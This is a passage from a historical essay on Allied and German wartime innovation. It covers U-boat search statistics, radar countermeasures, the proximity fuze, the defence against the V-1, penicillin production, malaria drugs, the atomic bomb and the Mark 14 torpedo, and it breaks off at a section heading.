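The command finally recognized the real cause in September. It then relied on the Naxos receiver, which had a fragile antenna that a crewman had to carry up through the conning tower each time the boat surfaced. The captain of U-625 was lost at sea when his crew had trouble getting the antenna down before an emergency dive.

Sternhell and Thorndike call the delay between the capture near Rotterdam and September "unexplained". Morse and Kimball suspected that the German air force and navy did not talk to each other enough, an explanation that fits other weaknesses in German research. Germany had the necessary knowledge for about half a year before the people who needed it could use it.

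### Measuring who was ahead

Dividing sightings by hours flown, as analysts did when they compared inshore and offshore patrols, was not enough here, because the number of U-boats in the Bay also changed from month to month. The analysts therefore worked out a sweep rate, the area effectively searched per hour:

**sweep rate = (contacts × area) ÷ (targets present × hours flown)**

McCue takes the searchable area of the Bay as 130,000 square miles. In August 1942 aircraft flew 3,200 hours and made 37 sightings, while an average of 5.35 U-boats were in the Bay. The sweep rate was therefore 37 × 130,000 ÷ (5.35 × 3,200), or about 281 square miles per hour. The aircraft found as many U-boats as a perfect searcher would have by covering 281 square miles in each hour of flight.

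The same calculation for other months in McCue's data gives these results:

| Month | Sightings | Hours flown | Average U-boats present | Sweep rate (square miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942, night patrols established | 37 | 3,200 | 5.35 | 281 |
| October 1942, Metox spreading | 18 | 4,100 | 9.39 | 61 |
| May 1943, 10-centimetre radar in use | 98 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 210 |
| August 1943, U-boats staying under | 7 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 24 |
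| January 1944, Naxos in use | 22 | 5,000 | 11.32 | 51 |

Between August and October 1942, the sweep rate fell by 78 percent, but sightings fell by only about half because more aircraft were looking for more U-boats in October.

The accuracy of the sweep rate depends on the estimate of how many U-boats were present. During the war the analysts had to rely on intelligence, which put the average for June 1942 at 3 boats. Dönitz's war diary, which the Allies obtained later, gives 5.23. The sweep rate for that month is 433 with the intelligence estimate and 249 with the diary figure. McCue uses the diary, so his results are more reliable than the wartime analysts' results.

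### McCue's test

The main rises and falls in the sweep rate matched the introduction of new equipment and tactics, and they remained after McCue removed the yearly cycle by two separate methods. The seasons could also have caused these swings, because Britain introduced its new radars in spring, when the days were getting longer and the weather was improving, while German replies tended to arrive in autumn. McCue first used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of figures into regular waves, to take out the wave that repeats every twelve months. He also used a regression on hours of daylight, which explained only 14 percent of the variation.

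He then estimated how the sweep rate typically responded to an innovation. He made one list of British innovations (metre-wave and 10-centimetre radar) and another of German ones (Metox, Naxos, orders to stay submerged and changes that made German codes unreadable). He counted each innovation as one unit, spread over several months if the device came into use gradually. He compared each list with the sweep rate to calculate the rate's average change in the month of an innovation and in each month afterwards.

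British innovations raised the sweep rate at once, and German ones lowered it just as quickly. The gain disappeared between one and two months later, and the rate then rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. Over the whole period, the responses to both sides' innovations favoured the British. McCue also found that sweep rates up to four months apart tended to be similar, while those further apart did not, though this pattern narrowly failed the usual test of statistical significance.

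The early reversal usually came before the enemy had a new device in wide use, and McCue suggests human causes for it. The enemy may have changed tactics, or crews may have become overconfident in the new equipment. People also often work better for a while after any change, until the novelty wears off.

These results come from only two years of monthly figures and two British radars, so a few unusual months could change the curves greatly. McCue also dated the start of night radar patrols to May 1942, a month before the official date, because the sweep rate rose in May. This choice partly builds the immediate British gain into the result. The direction of the first response is believable because the raw figures show it too, but the later swings are much less reliable.

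### Why staying underwater worked

In McCue's analysis, the most effective German answer was Dönitz's order that U-boats cross the Bay submerged as much as possible, which he gave in July 1942 and again in July 1943. The first order lost its effect as captains stopped following it. After the second, the sweep rate fell to 24, and the effect lasted longer than that of other German innovations.

Submerging worked against radar at every wavelength, and against a lookout with binoculars. The navy did not need to know how aircraft were finding its boats, so the order to submerge worked even while its experts were blaming Metox. Dönitz could also put the order into effect by radio, without waiting for a factory to build new equipment.

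The *Offensive Search* chapter shows how much staying submerged slowed a U-boat crossing a band of water 300 miles wide. A boat that spent half its time on the surface crossed in 42 hours, 21 of them surfaced. One that spent only a tenth of its time on the surface needed 125 hours and was still surfaced for about 13 of them. Staying submerged longer cut its exposure by less than 40 percent and tripled the length of the crossing. Over the outward and return trips, it lost almost seven days that it could have spent hunting ships. McCue's simulations suggest that this loss outweighed the benefit of the boats saved.

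The sweep rate thus showed how well aircraft were finding U-boats, but it was a poor measure of their effect on the campaign. In the autumn of 1943, aircraft found almost no U-boats in the Bay of Biscay but still made them spend much of their time crossing it slowly.

Dönitz had earlier tried the opposite approach, which showed that a fast reply could be worse than none. In April 1943 he ordered boats to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with anti-aircraft guns, and he was so confident that he radioed the order to boats already at sea. Two months later he had them cross in groups, because a patrol aircraft carried only enough depth charges to destroy one boat. The British replied by flying in loose formation, so an aircraft that found a group could call the others.

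McCue reports 24 submarines sunk in the Bay in May, June and July, compared with seven in the previous sixteen months. The British were flying more, had better radar and had changed their depth-charge settings. The new German tactic also contributed, because it brought U-boats to the surface in daylight just when aircraft had become much more dangerous.

### The Allies misjudge Naxos

The Allies made a similar mistake about German equipment. When they learned of Naxos in December 1943, many airmen assumed that U-boats could now detect 10-centimetre radar from further away than the radar could detect them. Several squadrons turned their sets off completely.

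A device called Vixen was meant to disguise an aircraft's approach by gradually reducing its radar's power as it closed in, so that the signal at the U-boat would not seem to get stronger. It worked only if the crew first detected the U-boat at 15 miles or more, which happened less than half the time, and it arrived too late to prove its worth.

Sternhell and Thorndike checked the fear about Naxos against results from night flights over the Bay between October 1943 and January 1944. Based on earlier months, they expected 149 contacts. Crews sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable U-boats appeared on radar but vanished before anyone saw them. Even if Naxos caused the entire shortfall, crews still made 31 percent of the expected sightings. They would have lost most of those by turning off the radar, because the human eye could search only a fraction of the area, particularly at night.

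A countermeasure that works in a laboratory may therefore be much less effective in service, and the side facing it can lose more by abandoning its device too early. The analysts helped in the way King described, but by arguing against a change.

### Window over Hamburg

In the air war over Germany, Britain held back Window, a radar countermeasure it already had. Bombers dropped bundles of thin paper strips backed with aluminium foil. A strip reflects radar best when it is about half a wavelength long. The German Würzburg radar, which directed night fighters and guns, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British cut the strips to 27 centimetres. A cloud of strips produced so many echoes that a radar operator could not pick out the aircraft.

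The strips were ready in the spring of 1942, but British commanders worried that Germany would copy them. Anyone who found a strip could measure it and understand the idea, and Britain's own night fighters depended on radar that was vulnerable to the same trick. Germany had thought of it too and was also holding it back, keeping its research secret for fear that Britain would learn of it.

By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left in the west to use such a device, and Britain was getting radar that resisted it better. Churchill approved the British use of it in July. On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and 12 failed to return, a loss of 1.5 percent. Earlier raids on the city had lost about 6 percent of their bombers, which would have meant nearly 50 that night. The attacks on Hamburg that week killed tens of thousands of people.

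The Germans recovered first by changing tactics. Controllers stopped guiding each night fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bomber stream was heading, leaving the pilots to find their own targets. Other pilots flew day fighters over the target city and attacked bombers lit by fires and searchlights, a method the Germans had begun trying before Hamburg. A month after the first use of Window, a raid on Berlin cost the RAF 56 of 727 bombers, or 7.7 percent. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg, so the two loss rates are not strictly comparable, but the RAF's period of light losses was clearly over.

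In the autumn of 1943 German night fighters began to receive a new radar, SN-2, which worked at wavelengths of more than three metres. The strips that RAF bombers were dropping to jam German radar were far too short to affect it much. In March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg on a moonlit night.

This time the British were slow to identify the threat, but once again countering it took far less time. They could not examine an SN-2 until July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake. Within about two weeks, their bombers were dropping much longer strips to confuse the radar.

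It is hard to say whether Britain was right to wait more than a year before using Window. Earlier use would have saved bombers, but Germany had more aircraft to retaliate with at that earlier stage. Britain's fear of giving away the idea was mistaken, since Germany already had it. German bombers dropped their own strips over England that autumn, but there were too few bombers to make much difference.

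In the United States, Terman's Radio Research Laboratory did this kind of work. NDRC had set it up at MIT after Pearl Harbor and moved it to Harvard in March 1942. One of its staff, the astronomer Fred Whipple, helped develop a machine for cutting foil strips. According to Försvarets Historiska Telesamlingar, a Swedish organization for the history of military telecommunications, the laboratory's work alongside MIT's radar research produced ways to jam enemy radar and to protect Allied sets. The two laboratories could therefore work on the next countermeasure and the defense against it at the same time, before the enemy had used either.

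### Where the months went

Germany's responses to two Allied radars provide the clearest evidence about delay. Germany took 14 months from the first patrols with 10-centimetre radar to get an effective receiver into service, but only about four months from finding a 3-centimetre set to field an antenna for it. The second task was easier because German engineers had learned from Naxos, their receiver for 10-centimetre radar. They also started immediately because they assumed that a radar found in a bomber would eventually be used over the sea. They had not assumed this about the 10-centimetre set recovered at Rotterdam.

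Some of the longest delays were in adopting ideas that already existed. The snorkel, a tube that let a U-boat run its diesel engines just below the surface, existed in the Netherlands before the war. Germany occupied the country in May 1940 but did not put snorkels on operational U-boats until early 1944. Snorkels then made searching for U-boats by aircraft far less effective. The historian John Terraine argued at a symposium, published in the RAF Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992), that the device threatened to undo the Allied victory in the Atlantic and that only Germany's collapse prevented this.

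An Allied experiment in 1941 shows how scientists could shorten the time spent on a false alarm. Aircraft without radar seemed to be finding more U-boats than aircraft with it, and some people suspected the boats were detecting the radar signals. Coastal Command had crews off Brest switch their radar off in alternate weeks. They made 3 contacts in 528 hours with it off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. There were few contacts, but the results gave no reason to stop using radar, and later intelligence confirmed the suspicion was wrong. The German navy spent much of 1943 on theories about infrared and Metox without a comparably clear test.

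The Allies' better information came from codebreaking as well as operations research. For most of 1943 they could read messages that the Germans had encoded with their Enigma cipher machines, which helped them understand how the Germans were reacting. The Germans had to guess how the Allies were finding their boats, and *German Search Receivers and Radar* traces their mistaken theories through the U-boat command's own orders. King could not mention the codebreaking in his public statement of 1945, and it remained secret until the 1970s.

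His claim about speed holds up better, though the reply also has to be the right one. No advantage in either contest was permanent. Night patrols with metre-wave radar worked well for about four months before sightings collapsed, and 10-centimetre radar worked for about five before the U-boats began staying submerged. McCue argues that such short advantages were still worth having. He cites the physicist Herbert York's "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy will not respond. McCue adds a "fallacy of the second-to-last move", the belief that a new weapon is not worth building because the enemy will eventually defeat it.

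The Germans had a captured 10-centimetre radar set to study almost from the start, and a receiver could in principle defeat the radar. But while they worked out what it was, Allied aircraft used it to find hundreds of U-boats in the Bay of Biscay.

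## Which inventions reached the fighting in time, and which did not?

The United States was at war for three years and eight months, from Pearl Harbor to Japan's surrender. Before the war, people had expected a new weapon to take four years, slightly longer than that. Judging by the main programmes outside microwave radar, they were only slightly too pessimistic.

| Programme | Start | First use in war | Use at scale | Main cause of delay |
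|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze, at sea | August 1940 | January 1943 | 1943–44 | Making radio parts survive gunfire |
| Proximity fuze, against troops | August 1940 | December 1944 | December 1944 | Fear that the enemy would capture one |
| SCR-584 gun-aiming radar | Late 1940 | Early 1944 | Summer 1944 | Manufacture and training |
| Penicillin (American programme) | 1941 | 1942, in trials | First half of 1944 | Low yields from the mould |
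| Atabrine against malaria | Already on sale | Already in use | 1943–44 | Doubts about side effects |
| Chloroquine against malaria | 1941, as part of a wider search | None | After the war | Thousands of compounds to test |
| Atomic bomb | June 1940, under NDRC | August 1945 | None | Making the explosive material |
| Repair of the Mark 14 torpedo | December 1941, with the first complaints | – | Late 1943 | The Navy blamed its crews |

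Every new device and drug in the table that reached the fighting was under development before Pearl Harbor, so the early start may have mattered as much as the far larger budgets that followed.

### A radio that could survive a gun

An anti-aircraft gunner in 1940 had to set each shell to explode after a chosen number of seconds. For a shell travelling at 2,000 feet per second, an error of a tenth of a second puts the explosion 200 feet off, usually too far away to do any harm. Direct hits were too rare to rely on, and NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* describes them as well beyond the technology of the 1940s.

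By the spring of 1940, W. A. S. Butement and two colleagues in Britain had proposed a fuze that would detect the target by radio. It holds a tiny transmitter and receiver and uses the shell's metal body as its antenna. Waves that bounce off an aircraft mix with the outgoing ones. As the shell gets closer, the two move in and out of step once for every half wavelength of distance, so their combined strength rises and falls. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 600 metres per second, this happens 800 times a second. The variation grows as the shell approaches, and when it is strong enough, it trips a switch that sets off the explosive. Designers made the fuze most sensitive to the sides, where a bursting shell throws most of its fragments.

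NDRC gave the proximity fuze problem to a section under the physicist Merle Tuve in August 1940, shortly before the Tizard Mission brought the British design. Carnegie Science's *Developing the Proximity Fuze* recounts that scientists at the Carnegie Institution, which Bush headed, began the work.

The idea was much easier than the engineering. A shell leaving a gun accelerates at about 15,000 times the acceleration of gravity, so a one-gram part presses on its support as if it weighed 15 kilograms. The shell also spins hundreds of times a second. Radio valves were then glass bulbs with fine wires inside. Most people thought nobody could make millions of valves tough enough, and that it would be better to settle for a fuze for rockets and bombs, which accelerate more gently. Tuve and his colleague Richard Roberts insisted on testing this assumption first.

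Tuve's group started with the miniature valves used in hearing aids. They fired them from guns, dug them up, looked for what had broken and strengthened it. An ordinary battery would go flat in storage, so the fuze's battery held its liquid in a glass capsule that broke when the gun fired. The shell's spin then spread the liquid between the plates. This also made the shell safer to handle, since the fuze had no power until it was in flight.

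NavWeaps lists the rules Tuve posted for his staff. He told them to save time and never money, and to "shoot at an 80 percent job", because the best work would be "a total failure" if it came too late. This made sense for fuzes, because if a working fuze makes a shell seven times as lethal and half the fuzes fail completely, the average shell is still three and a half times as lethal as before. In January 1942 about half of a test batch worked, and the Navy decided this was good enough to start production.

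The cruiser USS *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber near Guadalcanal on 5 January 1943 with shells carrying the proximity fuze. By then Tuve's group had become the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. According to Allen, at one point the project occupied about 3 percent of all American physicists. By the end of the war, factories had made about 22 million fuzes, each with its own valves and battery.

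### The ban on using it over land

For almost two years after its first success, the proximity fuze was mainly a naval weapon. The Allied chiefs banned its use wherever the enemy could recover an unexploded shell, because German engineers might then examine the fuze. Ships could fire it over open water because shells that failed there sank.

The proximity fuze was useful to the Army because a shell that bursts in the air sends fragments over a wider area and into trenches, while one that bursts on the ground spends much of its energy digging a crater. Gunners could already produce air bursts with timed fuzes, but they had to know the range precisely. A proximity fuze set off the shell at the right height automatically, even at night or in fog.

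The ban ended in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive in the Ardennes. Allen describes an American officer, Axelson, whose position was under attack and who had just received the new shells. General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, had not yet permitted their use, but Axelson ordered his gunners to fire them. The attack collapsed when the shells began exploding above the German troops.

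The Allies banned the use of the proximity fuze where Germany might recover and copy it. This ban was easier to justify than Britain's long delay in using Window, the foil strips it dropped to confuse radar. The fuze was much harder to copy than Window, but a German copy would have done the Allies far more harm, because they were sending thousands of bombers over German guns. By December 1944, Germany had too little time left to manufacture its own. Nobody knows how many Allied soldiers the fuze would have saved in Italy or Normandy, so it is hard to tell whether the generals should have lifted the ban earlier.

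### Three devices against the flying bomb

The fuze had its clearest success over the English coast in the summer of 1944, when Britain's defences used it with two other American devices against the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany launched at London from ramps in northern France. The first V-1s arrived on 13 June, a week after the Normandy landings. The main attack began two days later, with about 100 a day coming within reach of the defences.

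Although a V-1 flew straight, it was hard to hit. It crossed the coast at about 340 miles per hour, or 166 yards per second, at a height of only 2,000 to 3,000 feet, which was too high for light guns and awkwardly low for heavy ones. A gun 1,000 yards from the V-1's path had to swing at up to 9.5 degrees per second to follow it, compared with about 2 degrees per second for a gun 5,000 yards away. The crews of the mobile heavy guns aimed by hand and couldn't keep up.

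The gunners also had to aim well ahead. If a shell takes five seconds to arrive, the V-1 moves 830 yards in the meantime. The new equipment divided the problem into three parts:

- The SCR-584, a 10-centimetre radar from the Radiation Laboratory, measured where the V-1 was. Once an operator had found the target, the radar kept its beam on it automatically. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, wrote in a despatch in The Gazette that this automatic following first went into action in the flying-bomb battle.
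- An electronic gun director, which the British called a predictor, calculated where the V-1 would be when the shell arrived. Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed it under an NDRC contract. It represented distances and angles as voltages, so it could update the answer continuously and send it to the guns.
- The proximity fuze decided when to explode, so the crew no longer had to set a time.

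Each device corrected a different error. Even an excellent fuze is useless on a shell that passes half a mile from its target, and accurate aiming is much less useful if the shell explodes too early.

### Moving the guns to the coast

Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defence, had been expecting the new radars and predictors since February, but they began to arrive only at the end of June. Hill wrote in his despatch in The Gazette that crews then needed intensive training, with whatever instructors could be spared from the battle.

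The guns were also in the wrong place. Hill and Pile had put them in hollows on the North Downs, south of London, to protect their radars from German jamming, but the surrounding hills blocked the view and produced false echoes. Fighters sometimes chased V-1s into the guns' area, so the gunners repeatedly had to stop firing. They couldn't use the proximity fuze there either, because a shell that missed might explode among houses.

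By July the main reason for this position was gone, because Allied bombing before the landings had destroyed most of the German jamming equipment. On the night of 12 July Geoffrey Ambler, a reserve officer who ran a textile mill in peacetime, was writing a note to explain new rules to the fighter pilots when he concluded that all the guns should move to the coast. Watson-Watt had independently reached the same conclusion, and the two took it to Hill the next morning.

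Pile agreed as soon as Hill asked him that afternoon. According to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, Pile's headquarters had already discussed a similar plan but thought Hill would probably reject it. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, notes that accounts still differ on who deserves the credit.

Hill acted without asking his superiors, because he feared the debate would last until the guns were too firmly installed to move. When his immediate commander suggested trying the plan on a short stretch of coast first, Hill replied that half-measures would be worse than useless. About 23,000 men and women moved with the guns, and the heavy guns were ready at dawn on 17 July. The Air Staff told Hill he would be personally responsible for the outcome.

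Over the next six days, 204 of the 473 V-1s that came within reach of the defences hit London, a worse record than in the week before the move. The guns did better, but the fighters, whose area was now split in two, did much worse.

Alexander reports that before the move, the guns had destroyed 10 percent of the V-1s they engaged. In the following weeks, they destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 percent. On 28 August, only four of the 97 V-1s that approached England reached London.

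The table below gives the totals from *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the official history. The percentages are shares of all the V-1s the defences observed, including those that never came near a gun, so they are lower than the weekly figures.

| | 12 June–15 July | 16 July–5 September |
|---|---|---|
| V-1s observed | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9 percent) | 1,198 (32 percent) |
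| Destroyed by fighters | 924 (32 percent) | 847 (22 percent) |
| Destroyed by balloon cables | 55 (2 percent) | 176 (5 percent) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43 percent) | 1,070 (28 percent) |

These later figures are more reliable than those the government released at the time. At a press conference reported in N.Z. Press Association's *Defeat of Flying Bomb*, the minister Duncan Sandys credited the balloons with bringing down 500 V-1s, more than twice the official total.

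If 43 percent of the V-1s had still reached London after the move, about 570 more would have hit the city. Dividing the credit is harder. British experts estimated that the proximity fuze alone was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the timed fuze it replaced. But the number of power-driven heavy guns also rose from 32 in mid-July to 379 in mid-August, new radars and predictors were coming into service, and the crews were getting more practice. The effects of the move and the fuze cannot be separated at all, because the guns could use the fuze freely only on the coast. The official history gives the move the largest share of the credit.

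Bombing the launching sites and supply depots achieved much less than the defences did. From August 1943 the Allies dropped nearly 98,000 tons of bombs on V-1 targets, over forty times the weight of explosive that V-1s delivered to London. The official history concludes that the defences won the battle.

Allied anti-aircraft guns defeated the V-1 late in the campaign. More than half of the V-1s that hit London in the main attack had landed before the guns moved, and the guns were most effective in the weeks shortly before Allied armies captured the launching sites. The equipment had taken almost four years to develop and manufacture. After the crews received it, training and the decision about where to put the guns caused the remaining delay.

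### Penicillin and the tank

Penicillin had been known for more than a decade when OSRD became involved. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey purified the active substance about ten years later. The team could not make enough for proper trials, and British companies were too busy with the war to help, so Florey went to the United States in 1941.

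OSRD's medical committee supported two ways of making more penicillin. One was to grow the mould on a much larger scale, and the other was to work out the molecule's structure and build it from simpler chemicals. Many chemists preferred the second, and Gross and Sampat report that some of them promised results within months.

A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois led the work on the mould. It found that a by-product of corn processing greatly increased the yield, and it looked for more productive strains. Earlier methods grew the mould only on the surface of liquid in shallow containers, so every extra dose required more bottles. Companies learned to grow it throughout a deep tank of liquid with air pumped through it, which let them increase output by using bigger tanks.

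One patient needed about a million units, so Gross and Sampat's output figures translate directly into patients.

| Date | Monthly output (units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion | Nearly 650,000 |

The figure for December 1943 is probably too low, because historians usually put American penicillin output for all of 1943 at about 21 billion units. Even so, almost all the growth came in 1944 and 1945. Gross and Sampat also write that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures. Penicillin became plentiful around the time of the Normandy landings.

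The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 to less than $1, so a course of treatment that had cost $200 cost under $10. The programme to make penicillin synthetically, which involved nine companies and two universities, never produced a usable supply, and OSRD closed it down once fermentation in tanks had succeeded. The chemists had trouble getting enough natural penicillin to study, and British and American teams did not fully share their results. Their work helped later researchers develop new kinds of penicillin in the 1950s.

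The synthetic programme's failure alone does not make it a mistake, because in 1941 nobody knew how much the yield from mould would improve. But the successful route needed less new science and more help from people who knew about fermentation and building factories.

### Fourteen thousand compounds and an old drug

In the search for a malaria drug, by contrast, the new science succeeded too late. The usual treatment was quinine, which came from the bark of a tree that grew mainly on Java. Japan seized the island in 1942 and cut off nearly all the American supply. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded Allied forces in the southwest Pacific, complained that for each division facing the enemy he might need two more to cover for men who were in hospital with malaria or recovering from it.

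A substitute, the German interwar drug Atabrine, was already on sale in many countries, including the United States. But it turned the skin yellow, upset the stomach and had a reputation for causing impotence. Soldiers avoided it, and generals hesitated to make them take it.

OSRD's medical committee studied the malaria drug atabrine while looking for a better one. Researchers first had to find out whether the side effects came from atabrine itself or from the way American companies made it. They also measured how much of the drug reached the blood, and found that a large first dose followed by small daily ones worked better than the usual schedule. By 1943 they had shown atabrine was safe and effective. MacArthur then made his troops take it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

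The search for a replacement malaria drug was much larger. Chemists and doctors tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A central survey tracked the results, though companies often wanted to keep their own compounds secret. Chloroquine, the best of the new drugs, became one of the world's main malaria treatments only after the war. German chemists had made the same compound in 1934 but put it aside because they thought it was too toxic.

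Troops therefore relied on atabrine during the war in its original chemical form. Research on how to use it took about two years and benefited troops who were already in the jungle. The search for new drugs was still a reasonable precaution, since the committee could not know in 1941 that atabrine would prove safe enough.

### The atomic bomb

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. A bomb can instead use plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, then called a pile.

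The five routes that OSRD was supporting in May 1942 were three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of pile:

- Spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, which pushes the heavier atoms outwards.
- Diffusing the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster.
- Bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, which turns the lighter ones more sharply.
- Making plutonium in a pile that uses graphite to slow the neutrons.
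- Making plutonium in a pile that uses heavy water for the same purpose.

The scientists leading the work proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before any had been shown to work. By the spring of 1943 OSRD had dropped the centrifuge, and it gave up the heavy-water pile soon afterwards. The remaining methods proved more useful in combination than as alternatives. In 1945 the Army passed uranium from one separation process to the next, so each began with richer material than the last.

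OSRD wrote more than 100 contracts for atomic research, worth $19 million, before it transferred the work to the Army in May 1943. The bomb was still a smaller programme than radar, on which OSRD had spent $28 million by April of that year. The Army's Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the value of OSRD's atomic contracts and almost four times OSRD's total spending. Most of the money went into plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium.

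The plants had to be so large because the first working pile would have made plutonium far too slowly. It ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942 and proved that a chain reaction was possible, but according to Gross and Sampat it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. A plant would have to work 840,000 times as fast to make that much in a month.

The atomic bomb came too late to use against Germany, although fear of a German bomb had driven the work from the start. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

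The project had also begun slowly. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium in 1939, but NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether the subject had any military value, and Roosevelt did not tell Bush to press ahead until October 1941. A faster start might have gained the missing ten weeks, but not the whole two years, because scientists identified plutonium only in early 1941 and did not yet know which route would work.

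The atomic bomb contributed little to the Allies' advantage in producing innovations during the war, although it looked more decisive than any other Allied invention. Radar crews could report faults and receive a better set a few months later, but the bomb had no users until the last days of the war, so the Allies had nothing to adapt until then. The bomb also took scientists and materials from other work while the fighting continued.

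### A torpedo nobody would test

The Mark 14 torpedo was already in service when the war began, yet American submarines did not have a reliable version until late 1943. It was the fast steam torpedo that analysts later preferred to the electric one, but in its early form it had three separate faults:

- It ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, so it often passed harmlessly under the target.
- Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set it off beneath a ship's hull, often fired too early or not at all.
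- Its contact exploder, which should have worked when it hit a ship, tended to jam if it hit squarely.

Submarine captains complained about their torpedoes from the first weeks of the war. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo, blamed the crews' aim or maintenance. The Bureau had fired almost no live shots to test the magnetic exploder before the war, partly because torpedoes were expensive.

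The torpedo's faults made one another harder to detect. A torpedo that ran too deep never touched the hull, so nobody learned that its contact exploder jammed. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes were running. The bureau accepted the result that August, but correcting the depth made the exploders' failures more obvious.

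Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder on their torpedoes in June 1943. A month later the submarine USS *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker and then fired one carefully aimed torpedo after another into its side. None of them went off, because they hit at right angles, the angle at which the contact exploder was most likely to fail.

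Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff and dummy warheads dropped from a crane onto a steel plate. In the drop tests, about 70 percent of the exploders failed when they struck squarely, but far fewer failed when they struck at an angle. His staff told captains to aim for glancing hits until workshops could fit a lighter firing pin. Submarines began taking the corrected torpedoes to sea that autumn, almost two years after the first complaints.

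None of these tests needed new science, and the fishing net test would have worked just as well in January 1942. The bureau had little reason to test the torpedo this way, because it had designed the weapon, helped to manufacture it and judged the complaints about it. Baxter warned that this arrangement would lead an office to overrate its own work. Tuve, by contrast, had told his staff that if the fuze failed in battle, the failure was theirs, whoever was technically responsible.

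## Why did German and Japanese science yield less military advantage?

German scientists and engineers produced several weapons that had no Allied equivalent. Maier (2002) recounts in *„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“* that the Allied teams who began inspecting German laboratories and factories in 1944 were astonished, and sometimes horrified, by what they found.

| Weapon | Early milestone | First use in war | What it achieved |
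|---|---|---|---|
| Me 262 jet fighter | First flight on jet power, July 1942 | July 1944 | Much faster than Allied fighters, but too few flew to stop the bombing |
| V-2 ballistic missile | First successful launch, October 1942 | September 1944 | About 3,000 fired, mostly at London and Antwerp |
| Fritz X radio-guided bomb | Drop tests, 1942 | Summer 1943 | Sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, but the Allies soon learned to jam such weapons |
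| Tabun nerve agent | Discovery, December 1936 | None | Germany made thousands of tons and never used it |
| Type XXI submarine | Design approved, 1943 | April 1945 | Sank no ships |

In August 1945 the US Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, said that Germany had been within six months of mass-producing new submarines, torpedoes and rockets, according to a Washington Post story that the Rider Institute (2025) reprints. But Germany would still have needed to train its forces and develop tactics for these weapons, and it had run out of time to do either.

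Germany built the first ballistic missile but needed 14 months to field a good receiver for 10-centimetre radar. Participants and historians have blamed the limited military advantage from German and Japanese science on divided authority, orders to stop long-term research, the treatment of scientists, shortages and Allied bombing. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they can be compared because they apply to different years and weapons.

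### Divided authority

The German army, navy, air ministry and large companies each ran their own research. A Reich Research Council had existed since 1937, but it achieved little under education minister Bernhard Rust, and in 1942 Hitler put Göring in charge of it. The encyclopedia article *Reichsforschungsrat* describes a meeting on 6 July 1942 about the council's work as a turning point in the regime's attitude to science. NDRC had first met almost exactly two years earlier.

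German radar work was still divided at the start of 1944. Soon after the air force recovered the British radar set near Rotterdam, the Germans formed a committee of researchers and engineers to catch up, and gave it generous resources. Yet on 1 January 1944, eleven months after the find, Dönitz was still asking for talks with Göring on putting all German work in high-frequency engineering under one authority. The navy had only just formed its own scientific staff, under the engineer Karl Küpfmüller, whereas RAF Coastal Command had had scientists at its headquarters since 1941.

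Maier warns against overstating this chaos. He points out that much of the story comes from German scientists and officials writing after the war, who described a weak minister, rival offices, duplicated work and officers who did not understand research. Many scientists also said they had only pretended that their projects mattered to the war so they could continue ordinary research. Both stories helped people who had to explain what they had done for the Nazi state. Walker (2024), in *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity*, credits the historian Herbert Mehrtens with a decisive break from this mostly apologetic literature.

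Maier tests this account against the record of one institute, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart. It developed substitute alloys for aircraft and contributed to mine detectors, torpedoes and a proximity fuze for attacking tanks from the air. After the war the western Allies recruited its staff for their own military laboratories, which they probably would not have done if the work had been a pretence. One institute cannot represent the whole country, but Maier also notes that German arms output kept rising until the third quarter of 1944 despite severe shortages, partly because researchers had found new processes and substitute materials.

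Bush and his colleagues had reasons to praise their organization, and the Germans had reasons to blame theirs, so the real difference between the two was probably smaller than the memoirs suggest.

Germany may not have needed its own OSRD. Britain had no such agency, and Bush called British research fragmented. Defence-in-Depth's *America, Russia, Britain, and Germany* (2017) observes that the American, Soviet and German governments all improvised new institutions in response to problems of mobilization. Britain's advantage over Germany was that its scientists were in contact with the people doing the fighting. The German navy had no such contact with scientists until it was losing.

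### Orders to stop long-term research

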